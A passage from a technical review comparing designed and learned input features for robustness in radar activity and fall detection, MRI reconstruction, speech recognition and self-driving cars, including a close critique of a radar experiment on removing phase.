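More data removes the benefit of the good transform, but in this example the bad transform is worse than no transform even with 100 examples per class.

Turgeman and Tirer saw a similar pattern in deep networks. Removing noise from CIFAR-10 photographs before classifying them reduced errors, and the relative gain was largest for training sets of intermediate size. However, the noise remover was itself a network trained on 15,000 other photographs. A fixed formula would have to achieve the same gain without such training.

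The inequality also doesn't account for how training works. Real and imaginary parts have the same mutual information with the label as magnitude and wrapped phase. Yet Czerkawski and colleagues found that the same radar network scored 81.5% with real and imaginary parts and 34.9% with magnitude and wrapped phase. When they trained a larger model for longer, with a separate set of layers for each component, the scores were 90.4% and 91.1%. The gap evidently came from the network and its training. Czerkawski and colleagues suggest that converting one format into another uses network capacity, especially in small networks with little data.

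The inequality concerns a single distribution of signals and labels, so a walker's overall speed counts as information in the training recordings even if it later causes the network to misclassify somebody on a treadmill. Turgeman and Tirer consider it obvious that a trained classifier benefits from processing that makes new data more like the training data. They expect processing to help even more under distribution shift than it did in their own experiments, but they did not test this.

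### The record in speech, vision and driving

Supporters of learned features often reply that limits on data and computation are temporary. Sutton (2019) argues in *The Bitter Lesson* that 70 years of AI research show a pattern. Building researchers' knowledge into a system helps at first, but progress then levels off, and the breakthrough eventually comes from search or learning with more computation. In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, for example, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. Computer-vision researchers once searched images for edges and other chosen features, but later abandoned these for deep networks.

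Sutton's examples mostly concern task performance, not robustness to attacks or new conditions. He explains them by the declining cost of computation, but cheaper computation does not by itself produce more recordings of falls. He also acknowledges that modern vision networks still use convolution and certain invariances, although he lists symmetries among the things researchers should not build in.

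*Deep Speech* illustrates how much work it can take to make learned features robust. Hannun and colleagues collected 5,000 hours of read speech from 9,600 people and mixed noise into recordings to make more training data. They used many short noise clips, because a network might memorise ten hours of repeated noise and subtract it. People also speak differently in noisy places, so they played loud noise through headphones while volunteers read aloud. On their own test set of noisy speech, the system had a word error rate of 19.1%, compared with 30.5% for the best commercial system. The commercial systems had presumably learned from different data, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of learned features. *Deep Speech 2* (Amodei, Anubhai and colleagues, 2015) later applied the approach to English and Mandarin.

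*Deep Speech* took spectrograms of signal power as input rather than raw audio, so a fixed formula had already removed the phase. At test time, Hannun and colleagues also shifted each recording 5 ms earlier and 5 ms later and averaged the network's outputs, which made the system somewhat more tolerant of delay.

Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016), in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, collected about 72 hours of driving data for training and trained one network to turn camera pixels into steering commands. The network learned to respond to the outlines of roads, although nobody had labelled any. The researchers argue that engineers choose intermediate goals, such as detecting lane markings, because people can interpret them, and that choosing goals this way doesn't guarantee the best driving.

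On a typical drive, the network steered about 98% of the time, not counting lane changes and turns onto other roads. Bojarski and colleagues assumed in simulation that each human intervention took six seconds. At that rate, the remaining 2% corresponds to 12 interventions an hour. They concluded that the network needed to be more robust and that researchers needed methods to verify its robustness.

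### Recent claims by developers

Camera pixels are already partly a designed input, because a camera converts the light it measures into a picture for human eyes. Tesla North's *Tesla FSD AI Demonstrates Superhuman Vision Through Blinding Sun Glare* (2026) describes Elon Musk's claim that Tesla's driving networks skip this conversion and use raw photon counts, which lets them see through glare. This is plausible. If 12,000 photons reach one pixel from the road surface and 15,000 reach another from a lane marking, a conversion that turns everything above 10,000 white erases the marking from the picture, while the raw counts still show the difference. But if the sensor itself has reached its maximum, the raw counts don't show the marking either.

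Tesla has published little evidence for the claim. Musk posted a pair of images, which cannot show how often the system misses a vehicle with either kind of input. Tesla gave NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, a presentation on photon counting in July 2025, but asked the agency to withhold the parts it marked as confidential (*Request for Confidential Treatment*, 2025). NHTSA notes that Tesla claimed in April 2025 to have eliminated degradation from glare, but the agency had no information on when Tesla deployed the update.

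According to *Tesla LiDAR stance accelerates NHTSA investigation into FSD* (2026), NHTSA escalated an investigation into about 3.2 million Teslas in March 2026 over nine crashes in which the cars allegedly failed to warn drivers that glare, fog or dust had impaired the cameras. At least one crash happened in 2023, before Tesla announced the new method, so the investigation does not refute Musk's claim, but it suggests that a car with learned features still needs a reliable check on its sensors.

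Other developers also favour learned features, for different reasons. Alex Kendall, chief executive of the self-driving company Wayve, says in Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0* that one general network avoids the cost of building a new one for each application. Waymo lets training determine how its system describes each vehicle or pedestrian, but doesn't use one undivided network. Waymo's Dolgov told Understanding AI that such a network makes it easy to get started but is "wildly inadequate" for full autonomy at scale.

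### How many examples safety requires

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua argue in *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training* (2016) that end-to-end systems need too much data when failures must be extremely rare. Both worked at Mobileye, which develops driving systems. If a system fails twice in a billion trials, a tester needs about 500 million trials on average to see the first failure. With far fewer, the tester cannot tell this system from one that fails half as often. Checking a failure rate of ε therefore takes on the order of 1/ε examples, and Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua expect training to take several orders of magnitude more.

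They propose dividing the system into parts whose errors testers can count separately. Suppose an accident happens only if several events z₁ to z_T coincide. For example, the camera misses a vehicle, the radar misses it too, and the vehicle is in a dangerous position. If each event is at most c times as likely after the earlier events as it is in general, then

P(accident) ≤ c^T · P(z₁) · … · P(z_T)

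If three events each have a probability of one in a million and c = 1.1, the bound is about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁸. When none of the events occurs in m examples, each probability is at most 4·log(T/δ)/m, with overall confidence 1 − δ. About 23 million examples with none of the events would therefore support this bound with 99% confidence, whereas testing it directly would take around 10¹⁸ examples.

This result depends heavily on c. The camera and the radar may fail together if wet snow covers both. If the radar misses one vehicle in a million overall but 10% of those the camera misses, c is 100,000. Measuring c also takes a lot of data. If the camera misses one vehicle in a million, testers need about 100 million examples to collect 100 misses. Even if the radar detected all 100 of those vehicles, its miss rate in such cases could be as high as 3%.

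Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also assume that the system almost never fails when all its parts work, and compare such failures to a tyre exploding. Supporters of end-to-end learning would dispute this assumption, because engineers may not have designed a part for every situation on the road.

Two later theory papers give some support to both sides, though neither studies sensor networks. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) analyses predictors that apply the same step repeatedly. The number of training examples required doesn't grow with the number of steps if the examples include the correct intermediate steps, and grows at most linearly if they include only final answers. But *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (2025) constructs a case where learning the final answer takes no examples, while learning the intermediate step takes many.

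Tesla's reply relies on the size of its fleet. In Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*, Ashok Elluswamy, who leads the company's AI software, says its cars generate the equivalent of 500 years of driving every day. That is about 4.4 million hours, so the fleet would take roughly 230 days to reach a billion hours. These recordings validate a network only if the same network was driving, so the count restarts with each new version. Elluswamy says engineers also test new networks in a learned simulator, but errors in the simulator could hide failures. *A Peek into Tesla’s Autonomous Future*, notes on his 2025 conference talk, lists safety guarantees among the main challenges.

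Waymo combines the two approaches. It trains three modules together, with error signals passing back through all of them, but tests each module separately. Engineers can then count the objects the system misses without restricting the sensor data it receives. This is consistent with Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, who call for parts whose outputs testers can check, not for inputs with less information. Mobileye's *Autonomous Decisions* goes further and favours separately engineered subsystems.

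Fall detection has no comparable fleet. To show with 95% confidence that a detector misses fewer than one fall in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 real falls without a miss. If one in four older adults falls once a year, testers would have to monitor about 12,000 of them for a year. A designed input doesn't reduce the number of falls needed, because testers still have to count the misses.

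## The case for building prior knowledge into the network or its training

The cadence-velocity diagram (CVD) removes more timing information than is needed to make a network ignore delays. Supporters of a third position try to avoid this by giving the network the whole signal and using prior knowledge to limit how the network processes it. They may train the network on altered copies of the data, build a known symmetry into its layers, insert a physical formula as a fixed layer, or start from a designed transform and let training adjust it.

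### Training on altered copies

Augmentation is the easiest of these to add, because the network itself stays the same. If g is an alteration that should not affect the answer, such as a delay, training minimises

average over g of Loss( f(g·x), y )

instead of the loss on the original recording x alone. This encourages the network f to give the same answer for every delay but does not guarantee it.

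Random noise is a special case, because training on it also gives some protection against attacks. Take a linear model that predicts y as w·x. Independent noise of variance σ² on every input value raises its average squared error from (y − w·x)² to

(y − w·x)² + σ²‖w‖²

so training now favours small weights. An attacker who may change the input by a total length η can change the output by at most η‖w‖, and small weights reduce this too. However, random noise of the same length typically changes the output by only η‖w‖/√m, where m is the number of input values. With 10,000 values, the worst perturbation has 100 times the effect of a typical random one. A model can therefore pass every test with random noise and still be easy to attack.

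### Layers that respect a symmetry

A layer is *equivariant* to a transformation g if transforming its input transforms its output in the same way, so that f(g·x) = g·f(x). Ordinary convolution is equivariant to delays. If the signal arrives one sample later, so does the output, except at the edges. A network of equivariant layers followed by an invariant layer is invariant for every input, even if the training data contains no transformed copies.

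Complex-valued radar images have another natural symmetry. If a vehicle stands a millimetre farther from the antenna, the angle of every pixel changes by almost the same amount. A stronger transmitter multiplies every magnitude by the same factor. Both changes multiply the whole image by one complex number, and neither affects what type of vehicle it shows. Chakraborty, Wang and Yu designed a network around this symmetry in *Sur-Real* (2019) because they considered data augmentation too slow and ineffective for handling it.

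Their network measures the distance d between two complex numbers by

d² = (ln(r₁/r₂))² + 2(θ₁ − θ₂)²

where r is the magnitude and θ the angle in radians. Multiplying both numbers by the same factor does not change d. Where an ordinary convolution computes a weighted sum, this network computes a *weighted Fréchet mean*, the point with the smallest weighted sum of squared distances to the inputs. The last layer uses only distances between values and their means, so a common factor has no effect there. Two values are enough to show this:

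| | First value | Second value | Mean with equal weights | Distance from first value to mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 at 0° | 4 at 60° | 2 at 30° | 1.01 |
| Both multiplied by 3 at 90° | 3 at 90° | 12 at 150° | 6 at 120° | 1.01 |

The network can still use the 60° between the two values, which an input of magnitudes alone would lose.

The proofs of invariance cover the Fréchet means and the last layer, but not the activation function that Chakraborty and colleagues added between the layers to help training. By their formula, this function raises every magnitude below 1 to 1, so magnitudes of 0.25 and 4 become 1 and 4. If the whole image is twice as strong, the magnitudes are 0.5 and 8, which become 1 and 8. The ratio between the two values changes from 4 to 8, so the complete network is not exactly invariant.

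Chakraborty and colleagues tested the design on MSTAR, a collection of radar images of ten types of vehicle, most of them military. They trained on 30% of the images and tested on the rest.

| Network and input | Accuracy | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetry-respecting, complex values | 98.16% | 44,826 |
| Ordinary, real and imaginary parts plus magnitude | 96.87% | 530,314 |
| Ordinary, magnitude only | 94.46% | 530,026 |
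| Ordinary, real and imaginary parts | 89.77% | 530,170 |

The new network was the most accurate, with under a tenth of the parameters. The paper's abstract reports 94% accuracy for an ordinary network given real and imaginary parts, but its detailed results list that figure for magnitude alone. The ordinary network did better on magnitude without phase than on real and imaginary parts, as supporters of designed inputs would predict. Yet the phase contained a great deal of evidence. When Chakraborty and colleagues set every magnitude to 1, leaving only the phase, their network still reached 97.00%, while the ordinary network assigned every image to the largest class and scored 45.98%.

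On a second dataset, of radio signals, the symmetry-respecting network only matched an ordinary one (70.23% accuracy against 70.68%), again using about a tenth of the parameters. The researchers did not test either network under attack or distribution shift. The results show that the constraint saves parameters and can improve accuracy, but not whether it improves robustness.

Most complex-valued networks use a weaker constraint, keeping ordinary weighted sums but making the weights complex. Multiplying by a complex weight a + ib uses two trainable numbers, while a general linear map from two real inputs to two real outputs uses four. The network can rotate and rescale a value but cannot treat its real and imaginary parts as unrelated channels.

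*Complex-Valued Neural Networks for Millimeter Wave FMCW-Radar Angle Estimations* (Kaiser, Daugalas and colleagues, 2022) compares complex-valued networks with real-valued ones of similar size. Both kinds estimated the direction of a metal reflector from the phase differences between antennas. The researchers recorded the reflector with ten radar devices and used six for training, two for validation and two for testing, so the test data came from devices not used for training. The best complex-valued network had a 14% smaller average error than the best real-valued one. The advantage was 8 to 26% across training sets of different sizes, and 17 to 22% when the researchers added noise to the data.

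This supports the idea that the right constraint helps most when data is scarce or poor. But the reflector stood in an echo-free chamber 1.4 m from the radar, and all ten devices were the same model. These networks also do not guarantee phase invariance, because they apply the activation function separately to the real and imaginary parts. A value of 1 stays 1, but rotating it by half a circle gives −1, which becomes 0.

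### Known operators

Sometimes designers already know part of the calculation a network needs to perform. In a CT scanner, the geometry determines which points in the body each X-ray passes through, so a network does not have to learn this from examples. *Learning with Known Operators reduces Maximum Training Error Bounds* (Maier, Syben and colleagues, 2019) proposes inserting such a calculation as a fixed layer and training the layers around it. Almost any calculation can be used, provided that error signals can pass back through it during training.

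Their theoretical argument starts from an ideal calculation in two steps, f(x) = g(u(x)). If the network has to learn u but contains the true g, its error is at most

|e_f| ≤ l_g · ‖e_u‖

Here e_u is the error in the learned step, and l_g is the *Lipschitz constant* of g, the largest factor by which g can magnify a difference between two inputs. If the network also has to learn g, the bound gains another term. In a longer chain, the bound is the sum of the errors of all steps, each multiplied by the largest factor by which later steps can magnify it. A known step has no error, so its term disappears.

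Suppose a calculation has three steps, each learned step has an error of 0.01, and each step can at most double a difference.

| Known step | Bound on the final error |
|---|---|
| None | 0.04 + 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.07 |
| First | 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.03 |
| Last | 0.04 + 0.02 = 0.06 |

Prior knowledge of the first step helps most, because the later steps would magnify any error in it. In sensing, physics also describes the first steps better than the later ones.

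The theorem gives an upper bound on the error that can remain after training, but reducing that bound does not necessarily reduce the error. Maier and colleagues say that they cannot predict the benefit of a known operator before running the experiment, and that their analysis doesn't cover the expected error. The bound also doesn't cover attacks, and a fixed layer that magnifies differences between inputs will also magnify an attacker's perturbation.

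The argument also requires the ideal calculation to contain the known step. Reconstructing an image from X-rays clearly meets this condition, but Maier and colleagues concede that knowledge of the ideal processing is limited for classes defined by people. No physical law defines a fall, so in fall detection the argument applies to the conversion of echoes into velocities but not to the choice of a CVD.

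Maier and colleagues give examples from medical imaging. The standard CT method multiplies the measurements by weights, filters them and projects them back through the image. They fixed the back-projection and trained the weights and the filter on incomplete scans. The trained method partly made up for the missing rays. Because each trained number kept its original meaning, they could compare the weights with published ones, and found them similar to a set that another group had chosen by intuition. The weights fit only one scanner geometry, so a new geometry requires new training.

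Another example is a trainable network built from a classical filter for finding blood vessels. It had less than 6% of the parameters of a *U-Net*, a widely used network for processing images, and scored about 0.960 against the U-Net's 0.974 on a measure where 1 is perfect. With a trainable noise filter in front, it scored 0.972 with 8.5% of the U-Net's parameters, and the remaining difference was not statistically significant. The forerunner paper, *Precision Learning* (2017), reports a larger gain for separating materials in X-ray images, where adding prior knowledge raised the similarity to the correct image from 54.1% to 88.4%.

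The example closest to a distribution shift is a method that converts MRI measurements into the geometry of an X-ray image. Maier and colleagues trained only two sets of weights, using simulated objects, and then applied the method to data from a real MRI scanner. The resulting image looked sharper than the classical method's. They attribute this transfer from simulated to real data to the small number of trainable parameters, but a visual comparison cannot show how often the method would fail.

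### The dispute over medical reconstruction

Medical imaging also offers the most direct comparisons of learned and designed processing under attack. An MRI scanner measures Fourier coefficients of an image, and collecting a complete set takes a long time. Faster scans measure only some of them, so many different images fit the measurements. Classical *compressed sensing* chooses a fitting image that is also simple by a stated definition, such as having few changes in brightness (low *total variation*). A trained network instead learns from complete scans which images are likely.

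Most such networks correct a rough image that a fixed formula has computed from the measurements. AUTOMAP instead learns the entire conversion from measurements to image, which requires many parameters when the image is large. A full matrix from 17,178 measurements to an image of 320 by 320 pixels would have about 1.8 billion entries to learn, whereas the inverse Fourier transform has no learned parameters.

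Antun, Renna and colleagues (2019), in *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction*, tested AUTOMAP and five other networks. For a network f, a scanner A and measurements y = Ax, their algorithm searched for a change r to the image x that makes

½‖f(y + Ar) − f(y)‖² − (λ/2)‖r‖²

as large as possible. The first term rewards damage to the reconstruction, and the second penalises large perturbations. Changes that were almost invisible in the original image produced severe artefacts. In the AUTOMAP experiment, the researchers added a small heart shape to a brain scan. As the perturbation grew, the heart disappeared from AUTOMAP's output, while a compressed-sensing method still showed it.

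All the networks except AUTOMAP used a fixed formula, but several of them were unstable too. Other failures had little to do with attacks. A CT network trained only on pictures of ellipses erased letters and card symbols that the researchers had placed in a scan. Three of the networks produced worse images when given more measurements than in training.

Part of this instability does not come from learning. Suppose that two images differ by a small tumour that the scanner barely records. A method that reconstructs both correctly must turn a tiny difference in the measurements into a large difference in the image. If the images are a distance D apart, their measurements a distance η apart, and each reconstruction has an error of at most ε, then the method magnifies some difference by at least

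(D − 2ε)/η

With D = 1, ε = 0.1 and η = 0.01, the factor is 80. This holds for any method, learned or classical. *The troublesome kernel* (2020), a follow-up to work by Antun and colleagues, also links instability to what the scanner cannot measure and describes a trade-off between accuracy and stability.

The comparison by Antun and colleagues also had a weakness. They searched for the worst perturbation of each network and then gave the same perturbation to the classical method, which nobody had attacked directly. Genzel, Macdonald and März (2020), in *Solving Inverse Problems With Deep Neural Networks*, attacked both. They used projected gradient descent, with a budget set as a percentage of the length of the measurement vector. For knee scans from the public fastMRI collection, the average reconstruction errors were:

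| Adversarial noise | Total variation | U-Net after a fixed inverse | Network that uses the scanner formula repeatedly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.39% | 8.18% | 7.08% |
| 1% | 10.34% | 8.67% | 7.67% |
| 2.5% | 12.96% | 9.84% | 9.20% |

The last column shows a known-operator design, in which a fixed step after each U-Net correction compares the image with the actual measurements and moves it towards them. This network had the smallest error at every noise level, but at 2.5% noise its error grew by 2.1 percentage points, compared with 1.7 for the plain U-Net. The physical formula therefore improved accuracy without making the network less sensitive to the attack. The error of total variation grew by 4.6 points, even though Genzel and colleagues chose it as a reference because it has mathematical guarantees of robustness.

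In *Measuring Robustness in Deep Learning Based Compressive Sensing*, Darestani, Chaudhari and Heckel (2021) explain how the earlier results can both be right. Using ten knee scans, they calculated separate perturbations for each of four methods (two trained networks, including a U-Net, an untrained network and a classical sparsity method) and tried every perturbation on every method. Perturbations designed for the U-Net had only a mild effect on the classical method, as Antun and colleagues had found. But perturbations designed for the classical method damaged it badly and had only a mild effect on the U-Net. The researchers do not rank the methods, because the search may have come closer to the worst case for some than for others.

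The untrained network is an extreme case of building in prior knowledge. It starts with random weights, and the software fits it to the measurements of a single scan, so only its structure favours realistic images. It has no training data from which to learn brittle patterns, yet it was also vulnerable to attack.

Darestani and colleagues also tested ordinary shifts in the data. They tuned or trained all methods on one collection of knee scans and tested them on another with thinner slices and more noise. They also tested shifts between knees and brains. All methods lost a similar amount of quality, so the best one usually stayed the best. The researchers were surprised that the classical method lost as much as the trained networks, since only a few of its settings depend on the data. Although the average losses were similar, both trained networks left visible artefacts in some brain scans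 after training on knees. The more advanced network, which estimates missing scanner measurements, also performed badly on the second knee collection until the researchers adjusted the resolution of the data by hand.

On 22 scans with marked injuries or disease, the trained networks reproduced the small abnormal regions more accurately than the classical method. This suggests that a designed method is not safer merely because it cannot invent patterns from training data, since it can blur detail that a doctor needs.

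The dispute was still open in 2024. *Deep Learning for Accelerated and Robust MRI Reconstruction* (2024), a review, finds no conclusive evidence that learned methods are more sensitive to worst-case perturbations than classical ones, and cites a finding that networks with the scanner's physics built in are as sensitive as plain U-Nets. In a small simulation, *Robustness and Exploration of Variational and Machine Learning Approaches to Inverse Problems* (2024) shows that an attack on total variation can noticeably increase the numerical error while leaving every jump in the signal in place. Which method counts as more robust can therefore depend on how researchers measure the damage.

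Training may matter more than the choice between fixed and learned layers. Genzel and colleagues added fresh random noise to the measurements throughout training. When they left it out, their iterative network's error rose sharply at about 15% adversarial noise in a test with handwritten digits. They suspect that the networks of Antun and colleagues were unstable partly because their training had not allowed for noise. This can't be the whole explanation, because *Stabilizing Deep Tomographic Reconstruction* (2020) reports that AUTOMAP, one of those networks, was trained with 1% noise. *Improving Robustness of Deep-Learning-Based Image Reconstruction* (2020) used adversarial training, which made a reconstruction network more robust than the other methods in its comparison.

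Robustness also depends on which measurements the scanner takes. Genzel and colleagues found that both total variation and a trained network were less robust when the scanner sampled Fourier coefficients along parallel lines instead of lines through the centre, even though the parallel lines covered more of the coefficients (about 23% versus 17%).

These results do not transfer directly to a fall detector, because a reconstruction can change gradually with the measurements, while a classifier has to switch from one label to another at some point. Genzel and colleagues showed the difference by adding a digit classifier after each reconstruction method. The classifier was almost always right under small perturbations, but its accuracy fell to zero as the allowed perturbation grew, even after total variation, which is provably robust as a reconstruction method. A person could still easily read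 the reconstructed digits.

### Front ends that start as a designed transform

A designer who trusts a transform only partly can use it as the starting point of a trainable layer. In audio, SincNet and LEAF usually start with filters whose frequencies are spaced roughly as human hearing separates them. SincNet trains only the lower and upper edge of each frequency band, so a filter 251 samples long has two trainable numbers instead of 251. LEAF also trains the later smoothing and compression.

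This restriction keeps every SincNet filter a band-pass filter, but it does not preserve the stability to stretching that Andén and Mallat proved for their fixed filters. Their guarantee weakens as the bands get narrower. A 2% stretch moves a 400 Hz tone by 8 Hz, which is only 0.16 of a band 50 Hz wide. If training narrows the band to 10 Hz because this separates the training examples better, the same shift is 0.8 of the band. An engineer can still notice the change by reading the band edges, which is harder with unrestricted filters.

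Genzel and colleagues directly compared fixed and trainable first layers, though for images. In their test with digits, the fixed layer was a designed matrix that converted 300 random measurements into a rough image, and the trainable layer started as the same matrix. For knee scans, they compared the inverse Fourier transform with a learned replacement, whose structure they restricted to keep the number of parameters manageable. A U-Net followed the first layer in every case.

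| Task and noise | Error with fixed first layer | Error with learned first layer |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, none | 9.79% | 7.88% |
| Digits, 10% random | 12.37% | 8.92% |
| Digits, 10% adversarial | 25.08% | 18.28% |
| Knee scans, none | 8.18% | 8.23% |
| Knee scans, 2.5% adversarial | 9.84% | 10.01% |

For the digits, training evidently moved the layer away from its starting point, and both accuracy and robustness improved. Genzel and colleagues had expected this, because the designed matrix was known to suit random measurements poorly. For the knee scans, training brought no benefit, and they concluded that the inverse Fourier transform was already close to the best choice. Whether a front end should be trainable therefore depends on how good the designed transform is. A Fourier transform of radar samples follows from physics, much as it does in MRI. The second transform in a CVD, however,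 is a guess about which features of a movement matter, so training has more room to improve on it.

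## The radar experiment on removing phase

Czerkawski and colleagues tested that guess. They trained the same two networks on Doppler-time maps and on cadence-velocity diagrams (CVDs), then attacked and delayed the test recordings. After ordinary training, the attack reduced both networks' accuracy to 0% on maps, but only to 58% and 27% on CVDs. This is the main experimental evidence that dropping phase makes a radar network more robust. The effect is large, but the experiment doesn't establish whether the missing phase caused it.

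### Recordings, networks and tests

The recordings come from a public University of Glasgow collection made with a 5.8 GHz radar. *A Novel Micro-Doppler Coherence Loss for Deep Learning Radar Applications* (2024), another paper from the same group, lists the six activities: walking, sitting down, standing up, picking up an object, drinking and falling. Czerkawski and colleagues used half of the 1,752 recordings for training, a quarter for choosing the best version of each network and a quarter (438 recordings) for testing. Each part had the same mix of activities, and the split stayed fixed.

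Both networks are convolutional. The larger one has a design the group had used before, and the smaller one follows a design by other researchers. On maps, the networks received the real and imaginary parts as two channels, so the phase was available to them. The researchers trained each network in four ways: on the original recordings, on adversarial examples, on delayed copies, and on the last two together. In every case they also added random noise as strong as the signal.

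They then measured accuracy on unaltered recordings, under attack and under delay. The attack was projected gradient descent (PGD) with 20 steps, which could change each value by up to 0.1. For the delay test, they stretched and cut the maps as in augmentation and used the worst of the shifts from 0 to 20 columns. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Network and training | Unaltered: map | Unaltered: CVD | PGD: map | PGD: CVD | Delay: map | Delay: CVD |
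|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger, ordinary | 86 | 88 | 0 | 58 | 76 | 85 |
| Larger, adversarial | 79 | 87 | 20 | 81 | 58 | 83 |
| Larger, delayed copies | 91 | 88 | 4 | 54 | 84 | 85 |
| Larger, both | 90 | 87 | 32 | 81 | 81 | 83 |
| Smaller, ordinary | 89 | 85 | 0 | 27 | 77 | 86 |
| Smaller, adversarial | 84 | 87 | 40 | 80 | 78 | 86 |
| Smaller, delayed copies | 78 | 87 | 0 | 62 | 70 | 83 |
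| Smaller, both | 84 | 88 | 35 | 81 | 74 | 86 |

Under PGD, the CVD did better than the map in all eight comparisons, by 27 to 62 points. Adversarial training was also more effective on CVDs. It brought the two networks to 81% and 80% under attack, and both still scored 87% on unaltered recordings. On maps, it brought them to only 20% and 40% under attack and lowered their scores on unaltered recordings by 7 and 5 points. The random noise in ordinary training evidently did not protect the map networks against PGD.

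Augmenting the training data with delayed copies made the larger network almost as accurate under delay as using the CVD did. Its accuracy under delay rose from 76% to 84%, compared with 85% for the CVD with ordinary training. Augmentation also produced the highest accuracy on unaltered recordings, 91%. The smaller network got worse on both measures, falling to 70% under delay and 78% on unaltered recordings, which Czerkawski and colleagues attribute to its limited capacity. Training on delayed copies alone gave almost no protection against PGD on maps.

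Delayed copies hardly changed the results under delay for networks trained on CVDs. Czerkawski and colleagues infer that the information the networks need is not concentrated at the start of a recording. They concede that networks trained on maps could therefore catch up with those trained on CVDs, given better training methods.

### Attacks computed on the other network

Czerkawski and colleagues also tried transfer attacks between the two networks. The table shows the percentage accuracy of the networks with ordinary training. The last four columns differ in how the researchers trained the network they used to compute the attack.

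| Attacked network and input | No attack | Ordinary | Adversarial | Delayed copies | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger, map | 86 | 39 | 50 | 24 | 45 |
| Smaller, map | 89 | 41 | 80 | 25 | 45 |
| Larger, CVD | 88 | 85 | 82 | 83 | 82 |
| Smaller, CVD | 85 | 79 | 85 | 81 | 77 |

Attacks on maps transferred well between the two networks, although the networks differ in design. This fits the account of Ilyas and colleagues, in which both networks learn the same brittle patterns from the same recordings. Attacks on CVDs hardly transferred. Transferred attacks never reduced accuracy below 77%, even for the smaller network, whose accuracy was only 27% when PGD used its own gradients.

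Czerkawski and colleagues conclude that the non-robust features of the CVD networks are less specific to the training data. If they are right, the remaining weaknesses may be specific to one network, like the blind spots that Crawford and colleagues found. The transfer results would then be better evidence for the designed input than the PGD results are, because they suggest that the CVD removed patterns both networks would otherwise have learned. However, weaker attacks on CVDs would also explain the transfer results.

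Training can give map networks some protection against transfer attacks. After training on both adversarial examples and delayed copies, the larger network kept 69% to 86% and the smaller one 64% to 81%. If an attacker has no access to the gradients, the choice of input therefore matters less than the PGD column suggests, provided that engineers train the map network to resist attacks.

### What the delay test measured

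Czerkawski and colleagues state that one column of shift lasts 4 to 8 ms, which would make the longest delay, twenty columns, 80 to 160 ms. These figures are hard to reconcile with the length of the recordings. In *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Self-supervised Vision Backbones Survives Distribution Shift*, Chelouche, Dobias and colleagues (2026) used the same collection and halved its 10-second walking clips to match the 5-second clips of the other activities. If the 148 columns of a stretched map cover a whole recording, one column lasts about 34 ms in a 5-second clip and 68 ms in a 10-second clip, so the longest delay would be 0.7 to 1.4 seconds.

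How worrying the result is depends on the length of the delay. A network that loses ten points of accuracy because somebody moved a tenth of a second later has learned something odd. But a delay of a second can cut off the end of a fall, so some loss of accuracy is reasonable.

Besides changing the delay, the test stretches the map to 148 columns, which makes every movement look 16% slower, and then keeps only 128 of them, which discards about 14% of the recording. Even a shift of zero therefore changes the input. That explains how the smaller CVD network could score higher in the worst case (86%) than on unaltered recordings (85%). Part of the drop on maps, from 86% to 76% and from 89% to 77%, may come from the slower pace or the missing columns. Separating these effects would require the accuracy on stretched maps at each shift separately.

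Changing the delay also affected some activities more than others. Czerkawski and colleagues measured how much the network's output for the correct activity varied as the delay changed. In the smaller network, the variance was 25.0 for falls, 5.9 for walking and 0.1 for drinking. A fall detector built on such a network would be least stable on recordings of falls, which matter most. The researchers did not publish this measurement for CVDs.

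### Moving the map along the velocity axis

The networks tended to classify any fast-moving pattern as "walking" when Czerkawski and colleagues shifted maps along the velocity axis. With a 5.8 GHz radar that sends a chirp every millisecond, one of the 128 rows covers about 0.2 m/s. They shifted the maps by up to ten rows, which adds up to about 2 m/s to the velocity of every part of the body. A person whose whole body moves that fast is travelling across the room, so "walking" is not an absurd answer, even if the limbs move as they do when picking something up.

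Other biases are more troubling. The networks associated falling and standing up with movement towards the radar, and sitting down with movement away from it. They were also more likely to predict walking when the shift was positive, and the researchers suspect that volunteers walked away from the radar more often than towards it during data collection. A network with these biases could miss a person who falls away from the radar.

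Czerkawski and colleagues did not repeat the velocity test with CVDs, and there is little reason to expect an improvement. A CVD keeps the velocity rows in order, so if the map moves up by ten rows, the CVD does too, and the body's overall speed is as visible as before. Removing phase therefore addresses only one of the two shortcuts the researchers identified.

### Chance, training runs and people

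With 438 test recordings, an accuracy of 88% has a 95% interval of about ±3 points. The difference between two such accuracies has an interval of a little over ±4 points, treating the two results as independent. After ordinary training, changing from maps to CVDs raised accuracy on unaltered recordings by 2 points in the larger network and lowered it by 4 in the smaller one. Neither change is distinguishable from chance. The 9-point gain under delay, with an interval of about ±5, is probably real on this test, and the gains under PGD are far too large to be sampling error. The larger network's accuracy under delay was practically the same with augmentation (84%) as with a CVD (85%).

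These intervals account for the choice of test recordings but not the randomness of training, and the experiment includes only one network for each setting. For example, the smaller CVD network's accuracy under PGD was 27% after ordinary training and 62% after training on delayed copies, although delays barely alter a CVD. The stretching that came with the delays may have helped, or the two training runs may simply have ended differently, in which case the 27% figure could have been much higher or lower with another random start. The direction of the PGD result is consistent across eight comparisons, but the size of any single gap is uncertain.

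Results from one split can also overstate a network's accuracy. Chelouche and colleagues criticise radar studies for relying on a single split and a single training run, often without keeping the people in the training and test data separate. Czerkawski and colleagues balanced their split by activity and do not report separating people, so the same volunteers may appear in both sets. SelaFD, a radar classifier, had a reported accuracy of 96.6% on the Glasgow collection with one random split. When Chelouche and colleagues rebuilt it and tested it on five splits that kept people separate, it reached 92.1%. They also switched off augmentation, so separating people may not explain the whole drop.

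Both inputs used the same split, so any advantage from familiar people could have raised both sets of scores. That advantage would distort the comparison only if one input made it easier to recognise how a particular volunteer moves. A Doppler-time map might, since it shows the exact course of each movement, but the experiment gives no way to check.

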